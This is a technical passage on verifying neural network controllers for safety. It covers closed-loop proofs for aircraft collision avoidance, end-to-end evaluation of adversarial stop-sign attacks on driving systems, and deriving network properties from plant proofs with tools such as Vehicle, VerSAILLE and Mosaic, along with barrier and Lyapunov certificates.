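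The method divides the possible positions and headings of the intruder into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, a network verifier determines which advisories each of the 40 networks could give. These checks take 14.8 billion input-output queries and 227 CPU-hours. An over-approximation of the aircraft's motion then gives the cells the intruder could be in one second later. The calculation repeats this step until the set of reachable cells stops changing, which happens 115 seconds after the aircraft lose vertical separation. The final set is an inductive invariant and contains no collision, so the system is safe for unlimited time. The aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart.

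None of the 14.8 billion answers provides information about collisions until the motion model connects one cell to the next. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like those Katz and colleagues checked "only sanity checks", which is harsh but fair if the question is whether aircraft collide.

The proof requires exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, and allowing slightly more variation in the turn rates breaks it. Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks that give turn advisories earlier. These tolerate a variation of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft, but they also alert more often. With errors of up to 5% in the intruder's position, the proof fails again, because in many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis can't rule out that the ownship keeps reversing its turn until it collides. Julian and Kochenderfer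 also couldn't verify safety when both aircraft fly at the same speed. These failures don't show that the aircraft would collide, since the reachable sets are over-approximations.

The aircraft's speeds explain much of the difference between this positive result and the collisions in ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran ran their own method on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same fixed speeds, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, and the rounded system was safe there too. The calculation took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about 2 CPU-hours. At these speeds, the intruder can't overtake the ownship. In the collisions from the random simulations, the ownship typically flew at less than 200 ft/s and the intruder several times faster.

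Other proofs cover the ACAS Xu networks themselves, without rounding. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, wrote ten closed-loop properties to complement the ten network properties. In each, the aircraft are at the same altitude and on a collision course, and they must stay at least 500 ft apart. The encounters are one head-on approach, two tail chases and seven approaches from the side. To construct an encounter, one can choose the time to collision and the intruder's speed, distance and direction, then use the law of sines to calculate the ownship's speed and the relative heading that would lead to a collision if neither aircraft turned.

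The ownship's starting position can vary by 5,000 ft to either side and by 200 ft forwards or backwards, while all speeds and headings are fixed. The system acts every two seconds instead of every second. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, verified all ten properties. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per property and NNV took about 39 hours.

These proofs don't conflict with the collisions either. In one property, the intruder starts 43,736 ft directly behind the ownship and flies at 900 ft/s while the ownship flies at 463 ft/s, and both tools proved that the ownship escapes. In the fatal tail chase, the intruder starts further away, but the ownship flies at only 114 ft/s. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that their benchmarks are not meant to cover the whole state space. Proving a plant property for ten small starting sets doesn't show what happens from the states between them, just as proving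 an input-output property doesn't show how the network behaves on inputs outside the precondition.

Their results also include a real example similar to the stable plant with the clipped controller. In two of the ten encounters, the tools' own simulations of the same flight produce different advisories at one step, and the flight paths then separate by up to about 1,100 ft to the side. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect small numerical differences, such as different solvers for the equations of motion. If they are right, a tiny change in the network's input was enough to change its output and the whole route. Both tools still found that the ownship is safe.

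### Fooled detectors and cars that still stop

Research on attacks against self-driving cars provides more evidence that a network can fail a robustness requirement without causing an unsafe result. A well-known attack puts a printed pattern on a stop sign so that the car's object detector misses the sign. Papers on such attacks usually report how often the detector fails. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) instead measured how often the car drives over the stop line.

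Researchers printed full-size stop signs with patterns from earlier attacks, filmed them on a road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used these detection rates in a driving simulator whose software tracks detected objects over time, plans the car's path and operates the brakes. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The simulated car never crossed the stop line, even though the detectors missed the signs in about 45% of frames, averaged over all distances, and in 71% under the most effective attack.

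The rest of the loop explains this. The tracker keeps a sign once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Detecting the sign also matters only while the car still has room to stop, which takes about 15 m at 30 mph. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m. The attack worked well further away, where missing the sign did no harm.

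The attack success rate itself can also be misleading. The 71% is for YOLO v2, an older detector that doesn't recognise even an unmodified sign beyond 20 m. Calculated from the detection rates that Wang and colleagues report, its miss rate for an unmodified sign is about 66% by the same measure. Most of the misses counted as successes would therefore have happened without the attack.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the car in mind. They made two changes:

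- **Relevant distances only.** The pattern no longer has to work when the car is too close to stop, or so far away that the detector would miss the sign anyway.
- **Realistic sign sizes.** The sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so small sizes are much more common than large ones. Earlier attacks gave all sizes the same weight during training.

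With both changes, the car crossed the stop line in about 70% of runs on average. Averaged over all distances, the rate at which the detectors missed the sign rose by only about a third for the three attacks involved, from 55% to 73%, but at the distances that matter for braking it more than doubled, from 31% to 69%.

The result also depends on the brakes. For one of the original attacks at 35 mph, the car never crossed the line if it could brake at 6 m/s². If it could brake at only 3.4 m/s², it crossed the line in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Apollo, an open driving system from Baidu, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. All of these tests used the same sign and detector, so the detector's robustness was the same whether or not the car crossed the line.

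Attacks on detectors can cause harm even without being redesigned. In a second experiment, a pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with a pattern from an earlier paper. The original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. The finding of no stop-line violations may also somewhat understate the danger, because the simulator determines at random for each frame whether the detector misses the sign. Real misses probably occur in several frames in a row, since consecutive images are nearly identical, and consecutive misses are what cause the tracker to lose a sign.

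Few researchers had tested for such effects. The survey *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of self-driving cars. Only 16 of the 63 entries in its tables (25.4%) test the effect on the vehicle's behaviour. For camera-based object detection, the component that researchers had studied most, the share was 7.4%. Earlier surveys had found such tests in 100% of cases for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech recognition. Cost is one likely reason for the difference, since Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable test vehicle at about $250,000. They also cite an estimate that an attack that fools the detector in 98% of frames may still fail to disrupt object tracking.

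More recent work tests the whole loop, and the cars do worse. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving systems whose trained models go all the way from sensor data to planned motion or control. They simulated blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that make non-existent objects appear. The attacks changed only the camera images, not the data from other sensors. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures. This result doesn't contradict the one about stop signs, because these attacks distort whole camera images.

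However, a low driving score doesn't necessarily mean a collision. The score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. On the 1,130 m test route, a car that stopped for good after 11 m without hitting anything would score about 1 out of 100, as would a car that completed the route but hit seven pedestrians. Only the car that hit pedestrians would violate an avoid property, while the car that stopped would violate a reach property.

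Tests on physical vehicles remain small in scale. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used model vehicles that travel at 1 to 2 m/s and measured changes in steering and computing time rather than collisions.

### Choosing a specification for a question

The right specification depends on what someone wants to know and what information they have. A car maker that buys a pedestrian detector can require input-output properties in the contract, and then has to check the whole car.

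After retraining, both kinds of property need checking again. Starting with the input-output properties makes sense because many take only seconds or minutes to check, and a failure identifies the affected inputs.

Finding the cause of a collision usually takes both kinds of specification. In the 159-second slow-intruder encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right at step 142. At that step, the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, although the intruder has hardly moved relative to the ownship. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. An input-output property could require the network to give the same advisory on both sides of the jump, and an engineer could check it without simulating more encounters.

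| Question | Specification to use | Limits of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vehicle collide with something? | a plant property | applies only to the modelled plant, starting states and disturbances |
| Can an attacker change the network's output with a small change to its input? | robustness | does not show whether the vehicle would then do anything dangerous |
| Should a car maker accept a supplier's network? | input-output properties agreed in advance | the car maker still has to check a plant property for its own car |
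| Did retraining break anything? | the old input-output properties first, then the plant property | the input-output properties alone can miss new collisions |
| Which component caused a collision? | a plant property to obtain the trajectory, then an input-output property for the suspicious step | if the network's output was reasonable, the fault may lie in the sensor, the preprocessing or the design of the system |

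## Deriving a network property from a plant property

For the stable plant in the previous section, a one-line calculation proved that keeping the network's output within ±0.5 guarantees safety. Larger systems need a method for finding such an input-output property and proving that it is sufficient for safety.

### Three lemmas

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, split the task using three properties:

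- The **system property** Ψ is a requirement on the closed loop, such as "the car never leaves the road".
- The **solution property** Φ is a requirement on the controller in physical units such as metres.
- The **network property** Ξ is a requirement on the network alone, with inputs and outputs that are scaled numbers.

The controller consists of the network N and the conversions on either side of it. If "scale" turns physical quantities into network inputs and "unscale" turns the network's output back into a physical quantity, then the controller is c(z) = unscale(N(scale(z))). The proof that the closed loop satisfies Ψ then has three lemmas:

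1. **System lemma.** For every controller c, if c satisfies Φ, then the closed loop with c satisfies Ψ.
2. **Scaling lemma.** For every network g, if g satisfies Ξ, then the controller built from g satisfies Φ.
3. **Network lemma.** The network N satisfies Ξ.

Only the system lemma involves the plant. Because it covers every controller, it still holds after the network is retrained, and only the network lemma needs checking again. If the plant changes, the system lemma needs a new proof and perhaps a stricter Φ.

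An interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step, works well for the system lemma but poorly for networks. The largest network that anyone has verified entirely inside such a prover has a few hundred neurons. Specialised network verifiers can prove the network lemma and have handled networks with up to millions of neurons. Neither kind of tool is suited to the scaling lemma. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to prove it the embedding gap.

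### A car in a crosswind

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide, adapted from a 1990 problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line, so the car is on the road if |p| ≤ 3. Its sideways velocity is v and the wind adds a velocity w. Every second, four things happen in this order:

w_new = w + shift, where the shift is between −1 and 1

p_new = p + v + w_new

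s_new = p_new + error, where the error is between −0.25 and 0.25

v_new = v + c(s_new, s)

Here s is the sensor's reading of the position, and the controller c uses the two most recent readings. The system property is that the car never leaves the road, for any sequence of shifts and errors within these limits.

The road itself, |p| ≤ 3, is not an inductive invariant. A car at p = 2.9 with v = 1 and no wind is on the road, but a second later it is at p = 3.9 if the wind does not change. No controller can prevent this, because a change of velocity affects the position only in the following second.

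The invariant therefore also has to limit where the car is going. Let q = p + v + w, which is the car's next position if the wind stays the same. The true next position is q plus the wind shift, so the car is sure to stay on the road if |q| < 2. The invariant is:

|p| ≤ 3 and |p + v + w| < 2

It also needs the latest reading to be within 0.25 m of p, which the sensor guarantees.

It remains to find out what the controller must do to keep |q| below 2. After one step,

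q_new = p_new + v_new + w_new = p_new + v + c(s_new, s) + w_new.

The second equation of motion gives v + w_new = p_new − p, so

q_new = c(s_new, s) + 2p_new − p.

The controller does not have the true positions, only the readings. Each reading is wrong by at most 0.25, and p_new counts twice, so 2p_new − p differs from 2s_new − s by at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If c(s_new, s) + 2s_new − s is within 1.25 of zero, q_new is therefore within 2 of zero. The next wind shift adds at most 1, which gives the complete budget:

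1.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 1 = 3

Positions within ±3 produce readings within ±3.25. The solution property is therefore:

whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s_prev| ≤ 3.25: |c(s, s_prev) + 2s − s_prev| < 1.25

This property has no variables for wind, velocity or time. Daggitt and colleagues proved the system lemma in the theorem prover Agda by induction over the sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors.

The output of the controller c = s_prev − 2s is exactly in the middle of the range that the property permits. The controller can be written as −(s − s_prev) − s. The first term cancels the car's drift over the last second, and the second term returns the car to the centre line within a second.

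Suppose the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air. The wind rises by 1 m/s, the car moves to 1 m and the sensor reads 1.25 m. The ideal output is −2.5. If the network outputs −3.7, which is within 1.25 of the ideal value, then q = 1 − 3.7 + 1 = −1.7. If the wind then drops by 1 m/s, the car ends up at −2.7 m, still on the road. With an output of −4.2, the same wind would put the car at −3.2 m.

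The property also requires the network to be sensitive to its input. As s goes from −3.25 to 3.25 with s_prev fixed, the ideal output falls by 13, so the real output must fall by more than 13 − 2.5 = 10.5. The network's Lipschitz constant must therefore be above 10.5/6.5 ≈ 1.6 m/s per metre. A robustness requirement chosen without looking at the plant could cap the constant below this value, which would rule out every controller that satisfies the derived property.

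The plant model is unrealistic in that it limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it gets. After a minute of steady increase, the wind blows at 60 m/s and the car needs a sideways velocity of about −60 m/s to compensate. Daggitt and colleagues describe the example as a toy scenario.

### Converting metres to network inputs

Their network takes scaled readings, z = (s + 4)/8, which map positions from −4 to 4 m onto the range from 0 to 1. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The output has no scaling. Since s = 8z − 4, the expression 2s − s_prev becomes 16z − 8z_prev − 4, and the network property is:

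whenever z and z_prev are between 0.09375 and 0.90625: 2.75 < N(z, z_prev) + 16z − 8z_prev < 5.25

This is the same requirement as before, but an expert on cars would have trouble recognising it. Converting it by hand takes a minute when the network has two inputs, but some specifications that Daggitt and colleagues work with are over 300 lines long, and networks can have tens of thousands of inputs.

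By default, engineers write the specification three times, for the training software, the network verifier and the theorem prover, and rely on their judgement that the versions mean the same thing. Daggitt and colleagues built a tool, also called Vehicle, to avoid this. The engineer writes Φ once, in metres, together with the scaling function. Vehicle generates a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and Agda code that connects the result to the proof about the plant. For the car it generates two queries, one for each side of the inequality. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

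Leaving out the scaling changes the specification. *Exporting to Agda*, a chapter of Vehicle's tutorial, uses the same car and theorem, but its specification passes the readings to the network in metres, which is correct for a network trained on metres. The ideal network for scaled inputs computes 4 − 16z + 8z_prev. Given two unscaled readings of 3 m, it would output −20 instead of −3.

Some inputs are not physical measurements. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives the example of a yes-or-no input that the embedding encodes as 1 or 0. The exact precondition is "z = 0 or z = 1", but every "or" makes verification take much more computation, so people usually write 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. A proof for the whole range is valid for both real values, but a counterexample with z = 0.97 corresponds to nothing in the real system.

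Vehicle also links the proof to one network file. It stores a hash of the file, and Agda rejects the proof if the file has changed since verification. This catches the mistake of reusing an old proof for a retrained network.

The derivation still relies on several unverified assumptions. Agda does not check Vehicle's result that the network passed. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the compiler translates specifications correctly for training and for Marabou, but did not prove this for Agda. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. In the car example, verifying the network with a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25 would leave a small margin for rounding errors.

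A more serious restriction is that Vehicle supports only linear conditions, because Marabou supports only linear conditions. The example of the car in the crosswind meets this restriction because the car's equations of motion contain only sums. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so even ordinary car following is outside Vehicle's scope.

### Control envelopes and monitor formulas

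*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proposes VerSAILLE, a method that accepts nonlinear conditions and derives Φ from an existing proof about the plant. That proof is about a control envelope, the rule that gives all safe actions for each state.

Differential dynamic logic describes the envelope and the plant as small programs. The program v := * gives v an arbitrary value, and ?Q lets a run continue only if Q is true. A differential equation can also be a program, with a condition that limits how long it runs. A star after a program means it repeats any number of times. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of the program α.

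*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a car on a line that must keep its position p above zero. The car's controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds.

Envelope: v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)

Plant: t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T

The envelope permits every velocity that would leave the car at a positive position after T seconds. The plant then moves the car for at most T seconds, with t as a clock. The safety claim is:

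T > 0 and p > 0 → [(envelope; plant)*] p > 0

The star means that the claim covers unlimited time. The invariant p > 0 holds because, until the next decision, the car stays between p and p + T·v, which are both positive. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can check the proof.

The envelope is not yet a controller, since it leaves the choice of velocity open. An algorithm called ModelPlex turns it into a monitor formula, which compares the values before and after a control decision. With a plus sign for the values afterwards, the formula for this car is:

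p⁺ = p and p + T·v⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

Under this formula, the controller may change the velocity but not the position, the new velocity must be in the envelope, and the clock restarts. A vehicle can evaluate the formula while driving and switch to a fallback controller when the network's action violates it. If the network assigns probabilities to several actions, the vehicle can instead take the most probable action that satisfies the formula.

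VerSAILLE checks the formula for all relevant states before anyone deploys the network. For this car the network must satisfy:

for every p: if p > 0, then p + T·N(p) > 0

For the network N(p) = −p, the condition becomes p·(1 − T) > 0, which is true for T = 0.5 and false for T = 2. With T = 2, a car at p = 1 gets a velocity of −1 and can reach p = −1 before the next decision.

The general query is "invariant implies monitor formula". Teuber and colleagues prove the following theorem about it. Suppose that

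- the envelope keeps the plant safe for unlimited time from every permitted starting state,
- Inv is an inductive invariant of the loop made of the envelope and the plant, and
- in every state in Inv, the network's action satisfies the monitor formula.

Then the loop made of the network and the plant is also safe for unlimited time from every permitted starting state.

The proof is by induction on the number of control decisions. The system starts in Inv. Whenever it is in Inv, the network's action satisfies the monitor formula, so the envelope permits that action. Every action the envelope permits leads back to a state in Inv, so the system is also in Inv at the next decision. The verifier never has to calculate a trajectory, because the proof about the envelope already covers the plant's motion.

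In terms of the three lemmas, the solution property Φ is "invariant implies monitor formula". The theorem and the proof about the envelope together establish the system lemma. For the crosswind, someone had to find the expression c + 2s − s_prev by analysing the equations, whereas with VerSAILLE an algorithm produces Φ once the envelope and invariant are known.

### Car following

Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their main example. The car in front drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which it changes, so v is negative when the gap is shrinking. The network sets the relative acceleration a, which is positive here when the rear car brakes. (The sign of a varies between formulas in the paper.) The equations of motion are d′ = v and v′ = a, and B is the strongest braking. The cars must never touch, so d must stay positive.

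The invariant requires that full braking would still prevent a collision:

d > 0 and v² ≤ 2B·d

When the cars are closing in at speed |v|, the gap shrinks by a further v²/(2B) under full braking, so the gap must be at least that large.

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits a = 0, which keeps the closing speed constant, if the gap will still be large enough after T seconds:

2B·(d + T·v) > v²

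For any other acceleration, both the gap and the closing speed change during the T seconds, and the condition becomes:

2B·(d + T·v + T²·a/2) > (v + T·a)²

To prevent a collision in the middle of the period, at least one of these conditions must also hold: the gap is still shrinking at the end of the period, the gap is growing at the start, or the closing speed reaches zero before the gap does (v² < 2a·d).

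For example, if B = 8 m/s², T = 0.5 s, the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 20 m/s, full braking would use up 400/16 = 25 m, so this state is in the invariant. With a = 0, the gap after half a second would be 20 m, which is less than the 25 m still needed to brake. For these values, the last formula gives approximately a > 3.8 m/s². The derived property therefore requires the network to brake at between about 3.8 and 8 m/s² in this state. Any value in that range satisfies the property, so the network could brake at the low end for the passengers' comfort.

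Teuber and colleagues used T = 0.1 and B = 100, for gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. If the units are metres and seconds, B = 100 means braking at about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the network results do not describe a real car. The proof also covers a trip only while the gap and relative speed stay within these ranges.

They trained a network with four layers of 64 neurons and found that about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. Simulations confirmed that some of these cause crashes. They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions with counterexamples. After two rounds, it satisfied the derived property everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake can take over. Verifying the property everywhere else took 124 seconds.

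For comparison, Teuber and colleagues ran four closed-loop reachability tools on 0.009% of the same states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for one control period (0.1 seconds of driving), and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR gave no answer. The comparison leaves out the work of finding and proving the envelope, which the reachability tools don't need, but that work is necessary only once and could be reused for the retrained network.

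### Nonlinear queries and Mosaic

The car-following query contains v², and expanding (v + T·a)² adds v·a and a². Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, though VNN-LIB 2.0 can at least express such products. The query also nests "and" and "or" inside each other, while standard tools require a simple list of input conditions followed by alternative violations.

General-purpose solvers accept such formulas but can't handle the network. Teuber and colleagues ran six of these solvers, including Z3 and Mathematica, on the car-following queries for the network before and after retraining, and none reached an answer within 12 hours. Their algorithm, Mosaic, divides the work between a linear network verifier and a general-purpose solver in four steps.

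**1. Add linear approximations.** Mosaic adds simpler linear conditions on either side of each nonlinear one and keeps the original. With B = 100, the invariant requires d ≥ v²/200. For speeds up to 100, a crude linear condition that guarantees this is:

(|v| ≤ 50 and d ≥ 12.5) or (|v| > 50 and d ≥ 50)

At a speed of 60 and a gap of 20, the exact condition is true, since 60²/200 = 18, but the linear one is false. More pieces would give a closer approximation.

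**2. Mosaic splits the inputs into regions** that don't overlap and have linear boundaries. It combines all the ways to violate the property within a region into one query, so the verifier analyses each region only once. The car-following formula becomes 20 queries, while a separate query for each feasible combination of conditions would give 86. For one of the aircraft networks below, the formula has up to 39 trillion combinations, which Mosaic reduces to about 19,000 queries.

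**3. Run a linear verifier.** The verifier nnenum lists every region where the network violates the linear version of the property. Within each region, each ReLU stays either active or inactive, so the network computes a single linear formula.

**4. Remove false alarms.** Some violations exist only because of the approximations. Mosaic puts the linear formula for the network into the original nonlinear conditions and uses Z3 to check whether a real violation remains. This check has one unknown per network input, regardless of the number of neurons.

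For ReLU networks and bounded inputs, Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic finds a violation exactly when one exists. Their implementation can also list all the regions that contain violations. Such a list was used to retrain the cruise control network.

A complete list can reveal faults that simulation misses. In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The Zeppelin flew for 30,000 time steps in simulation without crashing. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and Mosaic confirmed a concrete counterexample in 72 regions. The simulated turbulence was uniformly random, and the sequences of gusts that expose the fault almost never occur by chance.

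### Vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues' largest case study is vertical collision avoidance, the task in the VerticalCAS benchmark. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, 270 ReLUs in total, and chooses among nine advisories. As in ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which network is used. A near mid-air collision here means the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

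Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this problem, so VerSAILLE could reuse it and their invariant. The queries cover intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 ft, ownship climb and descent rates up to 100 ft/s, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
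| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
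| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the ownship has been following an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises it to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and a near mid-air collision occurs 6 seconds later. Because the encounter starts inside the invariant, a different advisory would have prevented the near mid-air collision.

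The number of regions is a poor measure of danger. Each region is a piece of the input space on which the network is linear, and many small regions can together cover very little of that space. The table does not show how large the regions are or how often real encounters enter them.

The two "safe" results cover every advisory except clear of conflict, which Teuber and colleagues left out, as Jeannin and colleagues had. A less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for these two networks as well. Each new advisory also determines which network is used next, so an encounter that starts with a safe network can continue with an unsafe one, and a proof for the whole system would require all the networks to pass.

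The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's fourth step, since the linear approximations alone produced false alarms.

### Violations without accidents

A network can violate a derived property and still keep its plant safe, if the violations occur only on inputs that never arise. In the crosswind example, a controller that outputs exactly s_prev − 2s for readings within ±2 m and wildly wrong values for all others violates the solution property. But if the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, |q| never exceeds 0.75, so the readings stay within ±2 m.

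An overly strict envelope has the same effect, because it marks harmless actions as violations. Engineers can check the counterexamples by simulating the closed loop from them, as Teuber and colleagues did for the cruise control network. A crash in simulation confirms the fault in the modelled system. If no simulation ends in a crash, the engineer can look for a smaller invariant or a more permissive envelope, or retrain the network anyway.

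### Finding the envelope

VerSAILLE needs an envelope and usually an invariant, which can come from published proofs. For example, *Adaptive Cruise Control* identifies conditions on a controller's inputs and outputs that keep all the cars on a road safe, whatever controller each car uses. Some tools also search for envelopes and invariants automatically. But a new kind of vehicle or manoeuvre may need a new proof, and the envelope is only as realistic as its plant model.

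The invariant for car following can allow unsafe gaps because it assumes that the car in front never changes its speed. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, their relative speed v is 0, and the invariant allows any gap above zero, even 1 m. But if the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car can count on only 5 m/s², the front car needs 56 m to stop and the rear car needs 90 m. The rear car must therefore stay at least 34 m behind, plus the distance it covers before it reacts.

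Prebet and colleagues removed this assumption in a case study on highway driving for the 2025 ABZ conference. Their model has a single lane, with another car ahead of or behind the controlled car. The other car may accelerate or brake at any time, within limits, and the controlled car's braking power and reaction time may vary during the trip. Their safety proof covers trips of any length and leaves limits such as the maximum speed and reaction time as symbols, so it applies to any permitted choice of values.

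Prebet and colleagues then derived a network property from this proof and used it to list all the unsafe behaviour of two networks trained in the case study's simulator, finding many counterexamples. They also found that the simulator didn't match the written specification, and tried to correct the differences. They consider this mismatch a major obstacle, because a network can learn to drive well in a simulator and still be unsafe in the model the proof covers.

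Network size is another limit. Teuber and colleagues note that robustness verifiers have handled hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny parts of the input space. Derived properties have to hold throughout the invariant, and the largest network for which they verified such a property had 270 ReLUs. Related work that learns barrier functions, which separate safe states from unsafe ones, had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings. Small networks are common in control, so this limit is less severe than it sounds. Teuber and colleagues say the bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of networks that are actually safe for unlimited time.

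### Requirements for learned components in aviation

Civil aviation already derives component requirements from system requirements. Under ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers allocate requirements for the whole aircraft to systems, and then to individual hardware and software items. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning extends this process to learned components. Developers are to record the safety requirements allocated to the component and its intended operating conditions.

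For the car in the crosswind, the record would list the road limits as a system requirement and the limit of 1.25 as a requirement on the controller, so an auditor could trace one to the other. To check whether 1.25 is strict enough, the auditor would also need the calculation with the wind shift and the three sensor errors.

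## Encoding plant and network together as one input-output question

One can add the plant's equations to the network and give the result to a network verifier, instead of deriving a requirement on the network from a proof about the plant. One period of the closed loop then becomes a single function that takes the current state x, runs the network to get the control action u, applies the equations of motion f and outputs the next state x⁺. An input-output property of this function is a plant property because the function contains f.

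A safety requirement usually covers more than one period. One solution is a certificate, a function of the state chosen so that checking one period proves safety for all of them. The other is unrolling, which chains together one copy of the composite of plant and network for each period up to a time limit.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function B assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

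1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0 for every next state x⁺ that the disturbances allow.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state, so the plant is safe for unlimited time.

The first two conditions concern only B. With no disturbance, a violation of the third is a solution to this query:

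there is an x such that B(x) ≤ 0 and B(f(x, N(x))) > 0.

The composite for this query contains the network once, the plant once and the barrier function twice. Its outputs are B(x) and B(x⁺), and its input x ranges over a bounded region. The region must include every state with B(x) ≤ 0, or the proof would not cover a plant that leaves it.

As an example, take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the controller u = −0.5x. The plant starts between −1 and 1, and states beyond ±1 are unsafe. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies the first two conditions. For the third, x⁺ = 0.7x, so

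B(x⁺) = 0.7|x| − 1.

If B(x) ≤ 0, then |x| ≤ 1 and B(x⁺) ≤ −0.3. The same certificate would still work if a disturbance moved the next state by up to 0.3.

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the composite is an ordinary ReLU network with two outputs:

y₁ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1

y₂ = ReLU(0.7x) + ReLU(−0.7x) − 1

For instance, the query can be whether any x between −2 and 2 gives y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ > 0, and no such x exists. In the composite, the tool can add 1.2x and −0.5x to get 0.7x before it computes any range, which avoids the overestimate from analysing the network and plant separately.

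If the third condition fails, that candidate is ruled out, but the plant may still be safe. Suppose the controller is u = −2x, so that x⁺ = −0.8x, and the plant starts between −0.5 and 1. The candidate B(x) = max(x − 1, −x − 0.5) satisfies the first two conditions. But x = 1 leads to x⁺ = −0.8, where B is 0.3, so the third condition fails. No trajectory is unsafe, because |x| shrinks by 20% at every step, and the function |x| − 1 satisfies all three conditions.

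### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V is for requirements that the plant settle at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies the decrease condition:

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

The plant also has to stay at the target once it gets there. If V and the closed loop are continuous and these conditions hold on a closed and bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ c, every trajectory that starts in the set approaches the target. No trajectory leaves the set, because V never increases. So if the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe state, V − c is also a barrier function.

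Verifying the decrease condition means searching for a state x with V(x⁺) ≥ V(x). The target always satisfies this inequality, because V is zero there both before and after the step. The search therefore has to exclude the target, and usually a small region around it where rounding errors could hide the decrease. In the example with x⁺ = 0.7x, V(x) = |x| falls by 30% per step, which is at least 0.03 for |x| between 0.1 and 1.

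### Certificates that are neural networks

For larger plants, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Two of the VNN-COMP benchmarks consist of such certificates. Kaulen and colleagues describe them in the 2025 report:

| | cersyve | LSNC-ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | safety certificate | Lyapunov function |
| Plant | nine common control tasks | quadrotor moving in a vertical plane |
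| State variables | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| Parameters | about 1,000 to 4,000 | 275 |
| States covered | a whole bounded state space | rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂ |

Each cersyve file contains the certificate, the controller, the plant and the safety constraints, and a tool can treat it as one network. The two inequalities in the postcondition correspond to the second and third conditions for a barrier function. An engineer can use a valid certificate to identify the states from which the plant is safe. The benchmark does not check a given set of starting states.

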